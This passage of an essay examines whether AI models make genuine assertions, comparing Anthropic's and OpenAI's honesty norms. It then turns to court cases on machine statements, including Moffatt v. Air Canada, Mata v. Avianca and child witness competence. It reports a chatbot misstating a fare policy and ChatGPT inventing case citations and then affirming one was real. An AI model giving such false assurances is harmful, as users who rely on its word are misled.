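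The constitution applies these norms to sincere assertions, in which a speaker says in her own voice that something is true. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's views. If a user asks for a persuasive essay or role-play, Claude isn't lying when it writes things it would otherwise deny. The driver who tells a stranger that the bridge is closed and the actor who says the same sentence on stage differ in a similar way.

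The distinction classifies some examples differently from MASK. MASK may count a false press statement written for a politician as a lie, but under Anthropic's norms the model is probably performing, since both it and the politician know the claims aren't the model's own.

A model can follow the rule only if it can tell when it is speaking for itself. The rule makes literal sense only if the model has views of its own, or internal states that work like views, but Anthropic can train a model to behave as the rule requires without settling whether it has them. The rule doesn't presuppose a moral sense, since the aliens who share information for mutual benefit could follow it without one. Beyond compliance, Anthropic wants honesty to be part of Claude's character, and it wants Claude to have good values generally.

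OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats honesty more as a default. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant shouldn't mislead the user by intentionally saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A user can override this explicitly, for example by asking the assistant to bluff in a game. This makes honesty look like something the assistant owes the user, because people can usually waive what they are owed. The word "intentionally" presupposes that the assistant has intentions, or that people can usefully describe it as if it did.

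Neither document makes the developer the author of every answer. A user who catches a model lying can complain that the model failed to meet the company's published standard, but can't infer that the company lied to him.

### Statements in law

Courts have to decide who is responsible for a machine's statement even when the philosophical question is open. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took his case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

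In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Eleven years earlier, Nickel had imagined a similar dispute, in which a company's ticket-selling system misses a price rise and the company disowns the agreements the system made.

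The decision supports the proxy account, but not conclusively. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. People can be liable for harm they didn't do themselves, as a homeowner may be when a loose tile falls on a passer-by. But the tribunal went further and treated the false information as the airline's own representation to its customer. Nobody at Air Canada had chosen the words, but this lack of control didn't excuse the company. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned fares, a subject on which an airline's chatbot plainly has authority to speak.

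US evidence law assumes that only people make statements. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the trial that someone offers to prove that its content is true. Courts usually exclude it, partly because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement has to be a person's assertion, so a machine's output isn't hearsay unless it repeats a person's assertion.

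A federal appeals court applied this rule in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant, accused of re-entering the country illegally, said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The judges reasoned that a marker placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. But the program had placed this one automatically, so they concluded that the program had made the relevant assertion, and that it wasn't a statement under the hearsay rule because a program isn't a person. We shouldn't read too much into their calling it an assertion, because the decision didn't depend on whether the program believed anything or could answer for what it asserted.

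Because the hearsay rule doesn't cover machines, their output is easier to admit as evidence than a person's statement, even when the machine is much more complicated than a clock. A proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to pass the reliability test that applies to human experts, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary took public comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. A judge applying it would ask whether the output rests on enough data and a sound method, which treats the machine as a technique rather than as a witness who gives their word.

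Courts have found it easier to assign responsibility when lawyers file fake citations generated by a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York relied on ChatGPT for a brief that cited cases that didn't exist. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that he has made reasonable inquiries. The lawyers asserted that the cases existed when they cited them to the court, whether or not ChatGPT had asserted anything.

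### Children in the witness box

English and American courts used to ask whether a child understood the duty to tell the truth before they would hear the child's evidence. In *Wheeler v. United States* (1895), the Supreme Court considered a five-year-old boy who had testified about his father's murder. The court held that a child's competence to testify depended on no fixed age, but on the child's intelligence and his appreciation of the difference between truth and falsehood and of his duty to tell the truth. The boy had said that he knew the difference, and that if he lied, the bad man would get him and the court would put him in jail. The Supreme Court allowed his testimony, although most of his answers show that he expected punishment, and an amoral agent can expect punishment too.

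Judges used this test to decide whether they could safely rely on what a child told them, although it looks like a legal version of the claim that assertion requires a moral sense. If a child who failed the test had been unable to assert anything, judges wouldn't have needed to keep her out of the witness box.

Many courts have since dropped the requirement. In English criminal trials, a witness of any age is competent if they can understand the questions and give understandable answers. In Canada, a child under 14 must promise to tell the truth, but since 2006 the law has barred anyone from testing whether the child understands the promise. Psychological research supports the change. Victoria Talwar and colleagues reported in 2002 that children's answers to questions about lying had little connection with whether they lied, but that children who promised to tell the truth lied less often.

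The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view of adults in 2012. A 26-year-old woman with the mental age of a young child said that a man had sexually assaulted her. The trial judge refused to let her testify because she couldn't explain the duty to tell the truth. The Supreme Court ruled that she needed only to be able to communicate her evidence and promise to tell the truth.

US federal courts still require an oath or affirmation in a form designed to impress the duty of truthfulness on "the witness's conscience", but they don't check whether the witness has a conscience. The swindler could take the oath and testify before a jury, although a lawyer could question her about her past frauds to show that she shouldn't be believed. A language model can also produce the words of an oath, but the rules on witnesses apply to persons, and a court couldn't imprison a model for perjury.
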